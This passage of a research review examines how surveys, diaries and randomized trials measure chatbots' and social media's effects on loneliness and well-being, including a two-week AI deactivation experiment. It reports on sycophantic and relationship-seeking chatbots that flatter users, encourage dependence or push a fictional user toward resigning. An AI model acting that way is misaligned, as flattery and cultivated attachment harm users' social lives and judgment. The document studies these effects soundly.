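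The count also depends heavily on how large an effect must be to matter. Using the 2020 results for passive Instagram use, Johannes and colleagues calculate that for about 22% of teenagers, the change in happiness with each extra five minutes would differ from the average by more than 0.3 points. If only a change of a full point counts, fewer than one teenager in 10,000 would qualify. That threshold seems too strict, because losing a full point of happiness to five minutes of Instagram would be extraordinary.

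In their reply to Johannes and colleagues, Valkenburg and colleagues say their later work accounts better for chance because it collects more answers per person and estimates the uncertainty for each person. In the study of 387 teenagers, browsing had a negative effect on 20% and a positive effect on another 20%, but the negative effect was statistically significant for only 5% and the positive effect for only 3%. They consider it safe to assume that social media harms the well-being of about 5% of young people, which would be nearly four million minors in the United States.

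One Dutch school is limited evidence for that conclusion. If browsing affected nobody, separate tests at the usual 95% level would still flag about 2.5% of teenagers in each direction. The researchers' model should produce fewer false alarms, since it also pulls estimates towards the average, but 5% and 3% are not far above what chance could explain. Better evidence for real differences is that browsing had a negative effect on 25% of the teenagers who felt envious while doing it, compared with 13% of those who didn't. Chance alone wouldn't produce that gap, although a gloomy spell could make someone both more envious and less happy.

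*Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same teenagers remain vulnerable to social media over time. It surveyed 297 of the teenagers for another three weeks, six months after the first round. Happy teenagers mostly stayed happy, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two rounds, but the estimated effect of social media on each teenager's happiness had a correlation of only 0.11. The effect changed between positive, negative and negligible for 51% of them, and it was negative both times for just 3%.

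The first COVID-19 lockdown fell between the two rounds, and Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects of social media change with circumstances. Noise could also explain the low correlation, but if the true effects had been perfectly stable, noise would need to make up about 89% of the variation in the estimates to bring the correlation down to 0.11. Both probably contributed. Either way, a company that used one three-week study to pick out the users its product seemed to harm couldn't expect to be protecting the right people half a year later.

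The group's newest results are much more negative. *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025) is based on diaries that 479 Dutch teenagers filled in every evening for 100 days in early 2023. For 60% of them, social media use lowered at least two of happiness, self-esteem and closeness to friends, and raised none of the three. TikTok, YouTube and Instagram had negative effects, while Snapchat and WhatsApp had positive effects or none.

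Social media may have become worse for teenagers between 2019 and 2023, as feeds chosen by algorithms spread. But the questions also changed, from the past hour in the earlier studies to the whole day in the diary. If a girl spends an evening on TikTok and doesn't see her friends, a question about the whole day can detect the loss, which a question about the past hour will probably miss. The longer period also produces more misleading correlations. A boy who is home with the flu will scroll more, feel worse and see nobody, and scrolling will look like the cause in the diary.

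*A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media* (Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that, over the same 100 days, depressed teenagers posted as often as the others and scrolled for as long, but reported feeling twice as insecure. A log that recorded only posts and minutes would make the two groups look the same.

### A diary after each chat

Some researchers have started to use diaries with chatbot users. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who turned to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. For two weeks, participants filled in an online form immediately or within a few hours after each of these chats. Its 12 questions covered why they had started the chat, how they felt before, during and after it, and what affected their trust in the AI. They could also attach the transcript.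 The researchers asked each person for at least three entries and collected 92 in total, along with 75 transcripts. They then interviewed every participant for 25 to 75 minutes.

Trust tended to grow slowly. Half of the participants recalled their earlier attitudes, such as doubting that a machine could offer emotional support or believing that AI was here to stay. Nine had first used AI for other things and then moved on to personal topics, in some cases by accident. Eleven trusted it more after checking what it told them, for instance against a doctor's advice. Learning to steer the AI, by giving it feedback or rewriting its instructions, helped 17 participants. One who felt disconnected from the AI's replies changed the prompt and, in the next diary entry, reported feeling "more seen".

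By the time of the interviews, 21 participants felt they controlled their conversations, and most said they didn't fully trust the answers and relied on their own judgment. Eleven described chatting as a habit or the AI as something like a companion. Thirteen raised concerns about misleading or inappropriate replies, and 12 about flattery, addiction or isolation.

The transcripts complicate this picture of users in control, because the AI used much the same personalized, positive and persuasive language across them. Volpato and colleagues suggest that such language helps build trust but also makes people less likely to remember that they are talking to a machine. If they are right, some of the users' confidence in their own judgment may come from the AI repeatedly agreeing with them.

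The diary also included details that a log would miss. One participant wrote that they had talked with their partner using a method the AI taught them, and that things had improved. If Ruth had kept this diary, she could have written on Tuesday night that she had sent the complaint.

Twenty-two of the 24 participants described difficult feelings that gave way to better ones during or after a chat. The study recruited only people who already used AI for support every week, which makes this result less impressive. That requirement excluded anyone who had tried it, felt worse and stopped. The study also excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, which probably ruled out some of the people most at risk. Of the 32 people who started the study, eight didn't finish.

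### Chats, clocks and whole days

A survey is event-contingent if a particular event triggers it, such as the end of a chat, and signal-contingent if a clock or a random signal does. The diary in *Generative Confidants* was event-contingent, so, like a log, it had no entries for days when a participant didn't use a chatbot. Participants could write about any company's chatbot, though, which a single company's log can't cover. Ruth's diary would have included Friday's chat, in which a second chatbot encouraged her to resign. But she didn't chat with an AI on Saturday or Sunday, so nothing would have prompted her to write about quarreling with her sister or giving up on the first chatbot.

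If the man who opened his chatbot mostly on bad evenings fills in a diary after each chat, the diary will cover the same 25 evenings as his log and suggest that 72% of his evenings are bad, even if he writes honestly. A survey sent every evening, regardless of what he is doing, would give the correct figure of 30%, as long as he always responds.

Signal-contingent surveys are worse at capturing chats. Six surveys a day that each ask about the past hour cover at most six of a person's 16 or so waking hours, so someone who has three short chats a week would report roughly one of them. Studies can combine the two methods, using random surveys to learn what a person's life is usually like and a short form after each chat to learn what the chat added.

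Even an event-contingent diary depends on people remembering to fill it in. Participants in *Generative Confidants* averaged fewer than four entries in two weeks, just above the minimum of three, although one said they chatted with AI six or seven days a week. Some participants probably left chats out, and nobody knows how they chose which ones to record.

Surveys sent during the day also can't record nighttime experiences as they happen. Researchers wouldn't send Ruth a survey at 3 a.m. to ask whether she was awake, but they could ask her the next morning how she had slept.

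The day reconstruction method, which Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced in 2004, covers a whole day in one sitting, possibly a long one, instead of interrupting participants throughout the day. Participants divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast, the drive to work or a meeting. For each episode, they note when it began and ended, what they were doing, who they were with and how they felt. This gives more detail than a single evening question about how happy someone felt that day, which combines a good morning and a terrible afternoon into one number.

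On Friday, Ruth's account of Thursday would have included 50 minutes with a chatbot and no conversation with a friend. Her account of an earlier Thursday would have included a call to Ines. A researcher comparing the two days could see that the chatbot might have replaced the call, even if Ruth hadn't noticed. The comparison wouldn't prove it, since Ines might have been on vacation, but it would give the researcher a reason to ask.

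The method's weakness is that it relies on memory. People may forget short episodes, and many chats are short. Someone who ended the day in a good mood may also remember the afternoon as better than it was. Still, a day is much easier to recall than a month, and the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used a loneliness survey at the start and end of four weeks.

### Regular surveys of chatbot users

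Other studies have surveyed chatbot users on a fixed schedule, usually less often than the Dutch studies did. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, surveyed 149 adults once a week for five weeks. They asked 89 participants to talk to an assigned chatbot about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the other 60 to use AI as they normally would. Attachment to AI rose by an estimated 33 percentage points in the group assigned a chatbot. In the final survey, the researchers also asked whether AI had reduced the time people spent with friends and family, which they could not have learned from usage logs.

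Weekly surveys can show that a person is growing attached to a chatbot, but not whether they felt lonely before opening it or after closing it. Finding that out requires surveying people at least once a day, and ideally several times. An experiment in which people gave up AI assistants for two weeks included daily surveys.

Another approach is to assign people a daily activity. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, had 296 first-semester university students spend two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a brief journal entry. The chatbot was built to be highly supportive, but texting it didn't bring the same psychological benefits as texting another student. A chatbot company's logs would miss this difference because they would cover only the chatbot group, whose conversations could easily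 be warm.

### The costs of asking so often

People miss some surveys, and they may miss more when they feel worse. Suppose the same man, who has 30 bad evenings in 100, gets a survey every evening and answers on 18 of the 30 bad evenings and 65 of the 70 good ones. His response rate is 83%, the same as in the 2020 study, but only 22% of his answers come from bad evenings, so the surveys make his life look better than it is.

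This is the same informative observation that affects logs, but it is a smaller problem here because the researcher knows that exactly 17 surveys are missing. The true share of bad evenings must therefore lie between 18% and 35%. With the log alone, it could have been anywhere from 18% to 93%. But the range widens quickly as people lose interest. In the study by Pouwels and colleagues, teenagers answered 77% of the surveys in the first round and 58% in the second, even though they earned €0.30 for each answer and a raffle entry for each complete day.

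Participants in the 100-day study missed some diaries because of illness, which is related to how happy someone feels. The organizers got 83% of the diaries on time by paying €1 for each one, sending reminders and contacting anyone who missed three in a row. They also gave participants 15 extra days to make up for missed diaries. Pay also affects who stays in a study. Chandra and colleagues paid participants for each part they completed instead of saving a large bonus for the end. They considered this fairer, but thought it might have contributed to the 25% dropout rate.

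The fewer surveys a person answers, the harder it is to detect effects on that person. Valkenburg and colleagues report that they could detect only fairly large effects (0.20 or more) for each teenager who gave fewer than 50 answers. If unhappy teenagers skip the most surveys, harm to them will be the hardest to detect.

*GLOSS* (2025) notes that participants often find frequent surveys burdensome, especially longer ones, so shorter surveys might help. It describes an AI system that uses data from a person's devices to work out what they are doing, so it can ask only relevant questions. Other researchers have used AI to predict when someone is stressed and send a survey at that moment. This is a good way to learn what causes stress, but it doesn't reliably measure how stressed someone usually is, because stressful moments are overrepresented. A study that does this should also send some surveys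 at random times.

Taking part in these studies can also change how people behave. For 100 evenings, the Dutch teenagers looked up their own screen time before reporting it, and some may have cut down after seeing the total. Volpato and colleagues asked people to reflect on their trust in AI after every chat, which could have made them more careful about trusting it. Chandra and colleagues repeatedly reminded participants that researchers could read their chats and told them to leave out identifying details, so participants may have been more guarded than usual. A study could measure the effect of repeated surveys by giving some participants only the first and last ones, then comparing their results with those of the other participants.

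Rare harms are the hardest problem, because frequent surveys are expensive. A study would need 10,000 participants to include about ten people with a problem that affects one user in 1,000. If each participant received 126 surveys and answered 77% of them, paying €0.30 per completed survey would cost about €290,000, before any raffles or salaries. People with the problem would also have to be willing to take part. Fewer than half of the students invited to the 2020 study agreed, and those who did were fairly happy overall.

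It would be cheaper to ask a very large number of users one or two questions, then frequently survey a few hundred of them. Some of these should be people whose first answers suggested trouble, and the rest should be chosen at random from the other users, so that researchers can tell which bad weeks are unusual.

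## Trials that checked on people after their conversations

Regular surveys can show how people feel on days when they don't use a chatbot, but they can't easily show how a particular conversation affected someone. To measure this, researchers can arrange the conversation themselves, keep the transcript and contact everyone later. They can then ask participants about regret, which Anthropic's study could count only if a user voiced it in the same chat.

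The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, ran one of these trials in July 2025 with 2,302 British adults. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had each participant pick a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answer questions about it. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss their problem for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model. A control group talked to GPT-4o for the same length of time about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants how they were and whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. About 95% of participants returned for this follow-up.

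Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also makes suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed them. People didn't seem much more cautious when more was at stake, as more than 60% reported following advice even about something like a career move or a large financial commitment.

Following the advice didn't leave people who had discussed a problem better off than the hobby group. The researchers combined ten measures of mood, health and well-being into one score. Such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1. Right after the chat, the problem group scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group (plausible range 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, and the plausible range included zero.

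### What the transcripts would have shown

An analyst with only the transcripts wouldn't have known that most people went on to act on the chatbot's advice, or that they ended up no happier than people who had talked about gardening or chess. The transcripts looked mostly good, because the conversations stayed on topic 98.5% of the time and the researchers found potentially harmful advice in just 0.09% of the chatbot's messages. A filter replaced those messages before participants saw them.

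Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether anything in the transcripts predicted who would follow the advice. People were somewhat more likely to follow it after chats with more suggestions per message, but the researchers didn't control the number of suggestions, so it may not be the cause. Following advice had no clear relationship with the chatbot's overall sycophancy or with how engaged the user was, judging by their messages, questions and objections. People's answers right after the chat about whether they intended to follow the advice were a much better predictor. A company might learn more about which conversations affect people's lives by asking that one question than by using an elaborate classifier.

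At follow-up, people who had followed advice about a personal problem rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who hadn't followed it. Their well-being also improved more. But people in the control group who had followed advice about hobbies showed the same pattern, so these differences are not good evidence that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are both more likely to take advice and more likely to feel better soon.

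By the follow-up, roughly 6–8% of participants had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or had clearly worsened. The rate was about the same among people who got personal advice as in the hobby group, which served as the control. Without that comparison, a critic could have made the opposite mistake and blamed ChatGPT's model for the deterioration of about one in 14 people who got advice.

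Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how either would have fared without AI. It also tested a single conversation, with extra safeguards, in a general population sample. It is decent evidence that one session of advice from GPT-4o has little lasting effect on the average person's well-being, but it provides very little evidence of how nightly chatbot conversations affect someone in crisis.

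### Can people's reports of following advice be trusted?

The 75.6% figure is self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. If people who ignored the advice were equally likely to do this in both groups, the true rates are lower but the gap between them is larger. For example, if 30% of them did, the true rates would be about 65% and 42%, a gap of 23 percentage points instead of 16.

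Exaggeration is more of a problem if it differs between groups. People may be more embarrassed to admit doing nothing about a failing marriage than not buying a new board game. If the hobby group answered honestly and about 40% of the non-followers in the advice groups exaggerated, the groups' true rates would be identical.

"Following" advice can also mean very different actions. Ruth could truthfully say she had followed Tuesday's advice because she sent the complaint, and someone who went for one walk could say they had followed theirs. But the researchers also asked, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Ruth would presumably have said no, which the company behind her first chatbot never learned.

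### Remorse in the chat and posts in the following month

*Taming Toxic Talk* measured what people later posted instead of relying on self-reports. Its researchers worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities and invited people whose comments had been removed and were rated as toxic by software. Some of the 893 unpaid participants were randomly assigned to a control group that never heard from a chatbot, and the rest got a message from a chatbot that tried to help them behave better.

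The researchers ran two waves with different chatbots. In the first, the chatbots asked people why they had written the removed comment, and many users found them condescending. In the second, the chatbots asked about online behavior more generally, and the transcripts looked much better. The share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. One user called the conversation "cathartic" and promised to spread less toxicity. Based on the chat logs, an analyst would probably have recommended using the second version everywhere.

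But neither version detectably changed people's behavior. Over the four weeks after the removed comment, people who got a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how many they posted or how many moderators removed. In the second wave, the researchers also checked whether Reddit suspended people's accounts and found no significant difference.

Some users may have given the chatbot the answers they thought were expected, and others may have meant what they said and then lost their temper again. The researchers found some support for a third explanation, that the reflective conversations came largely from people who rarely misbehaved and had little room to improve. People who had been more toxic before the study were more likely to have hostile conversations. If so, a reflective conversation mostly reflects how the user already behaved rather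 than any effect of the chatbot.

The trial could have missed a modest improvement, because toxic comments are rare for most users and each group had only about 100 people in the first wave and about 166 in the second. The treatment was also slight, with each side sending three messages in a typical conversation.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

People might need more than one conversation to change. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking" with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behavior. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal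 interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking version was formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. Warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more during the chat, by about 2.5 points on average.

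None of this carried over into their emotional or social health. After a month, the difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold chatbots was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covers loneliness and contact with friends and family, was 0.04, with a range from −0.02 to 0.10. These ranges are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

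A company that tested the two kinds of chatbot for a day would have picked the warm one. A month of ratings would have made the choice less obvious, so a longer log would have helped in this case. But a log of any length would have missed the health results, because those came from questionnaires.

Logs might contain signs of attachment, but these can be hard to interpret. At the end of the study, participants could finish immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. They reported being much sadder about the end of their weekly chats than those who finished immediately (65.6 against 35.9 out of 100), so the goodbyes do seem to reflect attachment. However, the coldest chatbot also got a lot of goodbyes, and nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to it felt more negative afterwards, so an analyst who counted every goodbye as affection would have misread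 some of them.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of becoming dependent, meaning they grew sadder about the chats ending while liking the chatbot less. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. "Dependent" seems too strong, because the label depends only on whether each person's sadness and liking rose or fell. The average rise in sadness also came mostly from the final week, when people were about to lose access, and some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal.

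### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Agreement, like warmth, can make a chatbot pleasant to talk to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested its effects in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In a three-week trial, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged the user, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters.

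Compared with the neutral group, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. If these had been ordinary users who gave thumbs up and returned, the chatbot would have looked clearly successful in their usage logs.

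Yet the sycophantic group was less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice (0.19 standard deviations).

The drop in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main outcome. They found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups on three of the four main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and thinking oneself better than average. The people without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and end, so the weekly comparisons are between kinds of AI and can't show that a sycophantic chatbot is worse for someone's social life than no chatbot.

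In another of the experiments, 592 people had one conversation about a personal problem and then imagined discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to have to work harder to be understood (by 0.18). This is a plausible way for a chat to replace a phone call like Ruth's to Ines. But in the three-week trial, the sycophantic group spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. Either these reactions rarely change what people do, or a question about total social time is too crude to detect one missed call.

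### The chatbot that was kinder than a stranger

A University of British Columbia trial by Li and colleagues allows the most direct comparison of transcripts with outcomes. For two weeks, 296 new students texted a chatbot, texted a fellow student or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. They filled in a standard loneliness questionnaire before they began and again on day 15. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

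Judged by the logs alone, the chatbot would have looked better than the human partners. Students sent eight to ten messages a day in both groups, so message counts did not separate the two. But the researchers' analysis of the texts found that the chatbot showed more empathy and engagement than the human partners did, according to Petrova's *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (2026). UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that chatting with it also left students in a less negative mood at the time than journaling did.

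The transcripts did contain a clue in the students' own messages, which expressed far less empathy towards the chatbot than towards other students. Li suggests that caring for someone else may be part of what makes people less lonely. The trial didn't test this, and there are simpler explanations. A fellow student can invite you to a party, and a third of the pairs swapped contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in person before they started texting, which gave them an advantage over the chatbot.

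Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so the result may not apply to people who are isolated and have nobody to text. Other AI products may still reduce loneliness. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app called Flourish, found very small improvements in students' loneliness and sense of belonging.

### Good chats and later outcomes

The more appealing conversations did not lead to better outcomes later in any of these five trials. In three of them, they made no detectable difference. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their social interactions, and loneliness fell less among students who texted the more empathetic chatbot than among those who texted each other. The trials suggest that a company can't tell from the pleasantness of a chat how the user will be doing in a few weeks. They don't show that pleasant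 chats are bad for people in general, since the more empathetic chatbot did no worse than a journal.

Logs can miss benefits as well. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, participants whose chatbot had their personal details were slightly more likely to report following its advice than participants whose chatbot did not (77.7% against 73.6%), and their well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But the two groups' transcripts contained suggestions at about the same rate.

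All five trials used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and current models may have different effects. The conversations were also artificial to varying degrees. In four of the trials, people talked to a chatbot because a researcher had asked them to, rather than because they were upset. This removes the problem of informative observation, but it also changes what people talk about. In the 28-day trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people assigned personal topics used 43.1% of their conversations mainly for emotional support, compared with 9.6% for people who could talk about anything. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects they found may be larger than those of everyday use.

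In other ways, the tasks probably made effects smaller. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the chatbot for about 100 to 200 minutes in total over the month. That is too little time to displace much of anyone's social life, and some people spend that long with a companion app in one evening.

The follow-ups were short too. Luettgau and colleagues waited two to three weeks after the conversation, and *Taming Toxic Talk* tracked posts for four weeks. The other three trials took their final measurements as the chats were ending, so they can't show whether the effects lasted or whether new ones appeared later. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships over five days and gave them the last survey straight after the fifth chat. It found that several changes in how people saw the AI came mainly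 from repeated use rather than personalization, a result that a study of one conversation would have missed.

Akbulut and colleagues also tried to measure reliance without asking participants about it. In one task, an AI suggested new uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants were told that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers, so anyone who accepted the impossible suggestions was relying on the AI too much. This method avoids errors from exaggeration and bad memory, but accepting an impossible use for an object is very different from quitting a job on a chatbot's advice.

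Companies could avoid many of these problems because they often test new versions of a chatbot on randomly selected users, who talk to it about difficulties they actually have. If the company also sent everyone in the test a few questions three weeks later, including people who had stopped using the chatbot, it could learn whether the version people liked more was also better for them.

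## Taking AI assistants away for two weeks

Those trials mostly assigned people conversations with a chatbot. In a deactivation experiment, researchers recruit people who already use a product, pay a random selection of them to give it up for a time, and compare them with those who keep it. Researchers have run these experiments on Facebook users for about ten years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran one on users of AI assistants, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, and found that people who went without the assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

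### Two weeks off or one day off

The researchers screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. To qualify, people had to have used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least 15 minutes a day, browse mainly in Chrome, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of the 625 participants to go without AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day.

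The control group's one-day break made the two groups more alike, since everyone had signed up to give up AI and received some money for doing so. A control group that gave up nothing might have lost interest sooner or guessed more easily what the researchers were looking for. One day without AI probably has little effect on a person's social life, so the break should weaken the comparison very little.

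Participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 addresses of AI services. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes chats on a phone, so the researchers could tell if someone had gone back to ChatGPT. For other companies' chatbots on a phone, they relied on participants' own reports, and people in the two-week group could lose an $80 bonus by admitting a lapse.

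Participants answered questions about loneliness before the break, at the end of it and three times in between. Three of these five surveys also covered their social lives and work. On 11 other days, they got a short survey about how they felt, how many people they had interacted with, and how long they had spent socializing and working. Two weeks after the break ended, 442 people answered a follow-up survey, and 326 people shared their ChatGPT usage data.

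### Less lonely but no happier

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This effect is small, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. People in the two-week group also interacted with others in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). In the daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks.

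According to the paper's summary, people also spent more time socializing, but the evidence for this is mixed. The average increase over the two weeks was 0.13 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, but the gap between the groups grew significantly from day to day.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on people's emotional state, broader psychological well-being or time spent working. The last result is a little surprising, because one might expect people to work longer without a tool that speeds up their work. Perhaps they got less done instead. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a diary study in which ten South Korean workers and students went without AI for four working days. Some put tasks off until they could use it again, and others settled for rougher writing.

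At the follow-up, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The effect may not have grown, because the earlier figure is an average over the whole break and both estimates are imprecise. The published p-values imply plausible ranges of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the break and 0.03 to 0.30 for the follow-up.

At the follow-up, people in the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the control group, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among those who shared their usage data, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time spent on ChatGPT. If the logs are accurate, people went back to roughly their old habits and were still less lonely. They may have revived friendships that then lasted. Or they may have come to believe that the break had done them good, which could have led them to understate both their AI use and their loneliness. The usage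 data is too imprecise to settle this, and only about half of the original participants shared it.

### Harmless chats and missing conversations

This is the clearest case so far of an effect that a usage log can't show, because the conversations contained so little to worry about. Of the participants, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used AI for social purposes. Only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

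Zhao and colleagues suggest that people now ask AI things they used to ask each other. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. On Monday, Ruth asked a chatbot how to deal with her manager. Without it, she might have asked someone else at the dental practice, who might also have had her hours cut, and the two of them might have gone for a drink. The label on Ruth's chat, "How-To Advice", is correct, and a better classifier would not reveal anything more. Anthropic's screener would probably discard a request for a recipe before any model rated it for harm, and OpenAI's classifiers for emotional use would have nothing to flag. Both results would be right because the chats are harmless, but the important effect is on conversations between people, which the logs don't record.

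The improvement also came while people's logs were empty. A company looking only at its own records would have seen about 300 regular users stop using its assistant, and would probably have counted this as bad news.

Measuring time spent on AI would not have helped either, because participants who used it more each day did not benefit more from giving it up. Those who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. If AI made people lonely simply by taking up their time, the heaviest users should have gained the most. The results fit better with a change of habit. A two-minute answer from ChatGPT can replace a half-hour phone call, and someone who has had an account for three years has had plenty of time to get out of the habit of calling people.

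There are also more ordinary explanations. Both measures were self-reported, and people may remember fairly well when they signed up but estimate their daily use poorly, which could hide a real link to daily use. Early adopters also differ from later ones. For example, they might be more likely to work from home and so benefit more from a reason to talk to someone.

### Weighing the evidence

The main result has a p-value of 0.03, which means if giving up AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The researchers registered loneliness and emotional state in advance as separate predictions, so they did not correct for having tested both. This is a normal choice, but a simple correction for two tests would have raised the p-value to about 0.06.

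The study was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, three times the size of the effect it found. Surveying people repeatedly made the estimates more precise, but an estimate still had to be about 0.09 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05, a study like this could get a significant result only by overestimating it.

Zhao and colleagues also departed from their registered plan to compare the groups' loneliness at the end of the break, and instead used all five surveys in their main analysis. They report that an end-of-break comparison, weighted to account for dropouts, gave an estimate of similar size and direction. This is reassuring about the size of the effect, but the end-of-break estimate may not be statistically significant.

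Attrition is a bigger concern. By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the two-week group had dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group, who had only $5.71 to gain from their day without AI. About 37 more controls would have finished if their group had dropped out at the lower rate. If those 37 left because they were busy with friends, the remaining controls would be lonelier than the full group, and giving up AI would look better than it was.

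Dropouts could explain the whole effect only if the 37 controls who left ended up about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, after adjusting for how lonely they all were at the start. That seems unlikely, but a difference of about 0.1 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The bias could also run the other way, if the missing controls were unusually lonely. The statistical methods adjust for dropouts, but this relies on the assumption that people's recorded answers explain who left.

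Imperfect compliance probably made the effect look smaller. Of the people in the two-week group who finished, 19% had used AI when they weren't supposed to. If these people got no benefit, the effect on those who fully complied would be about 0.12 standard deviations instead of 0.10.

Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks and keeps getting surveys about their social life may well guess what the researchers expect to find. However, participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably also have reported feeling happier, and the two-week group did not. The wish to please is therefore a less convincing explanation for the whole result, although the surveys' many questions about other people may have drawn attention to that topic in particular.

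The sample consisted of people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who couldn't do their job without it would probably have refused, while people who suspected they relied on it too much may have been glad to take part. The effect on other users could therefore be larger or smaller. OpenAI helped pay for the participants, but it had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it, and the result is unfavorable to its product.

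### Did more contact cause the drop in loneliness?

The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Zhao and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They found that people's social lives one week into the break helped predict how lonely they were at the end. More time spent socializing accounted for a drop in loneliness of 0.025 standard deviations, with a plausible range that almost included zero (0.001 to 0.057). Greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for a drop of 0.054.

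The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it warrants caution because they randomly assigned who gave up AI but not who spent time with friends. Something else, such as a new relationship, could have made some participants both more sociable and less lonely. The break's overall effect on social satisfaction also narrowly missed statistical significance.

Participants' written answers about the break give the idea some support. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. But only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. Slightly more (9.2%) mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 8.5% said they felt more present in conversations. Some of the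 benefit may come from spending less time on a device, which has little to do with unasked questions. The analysis also left out the control group, some of whom might have described improvements after two ordinary weeks.

### What happened when people quit Facebook and Instagram

Earlier social media experiments can help us judge whether these results are typical. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid a random selection of Facebook users $102 to stay off it for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran two much larger trials with Meta, which owns both platforms, before the 2020 presidential election. Like the AI study, these larger trials used a control group of people who quit for a shorter time.

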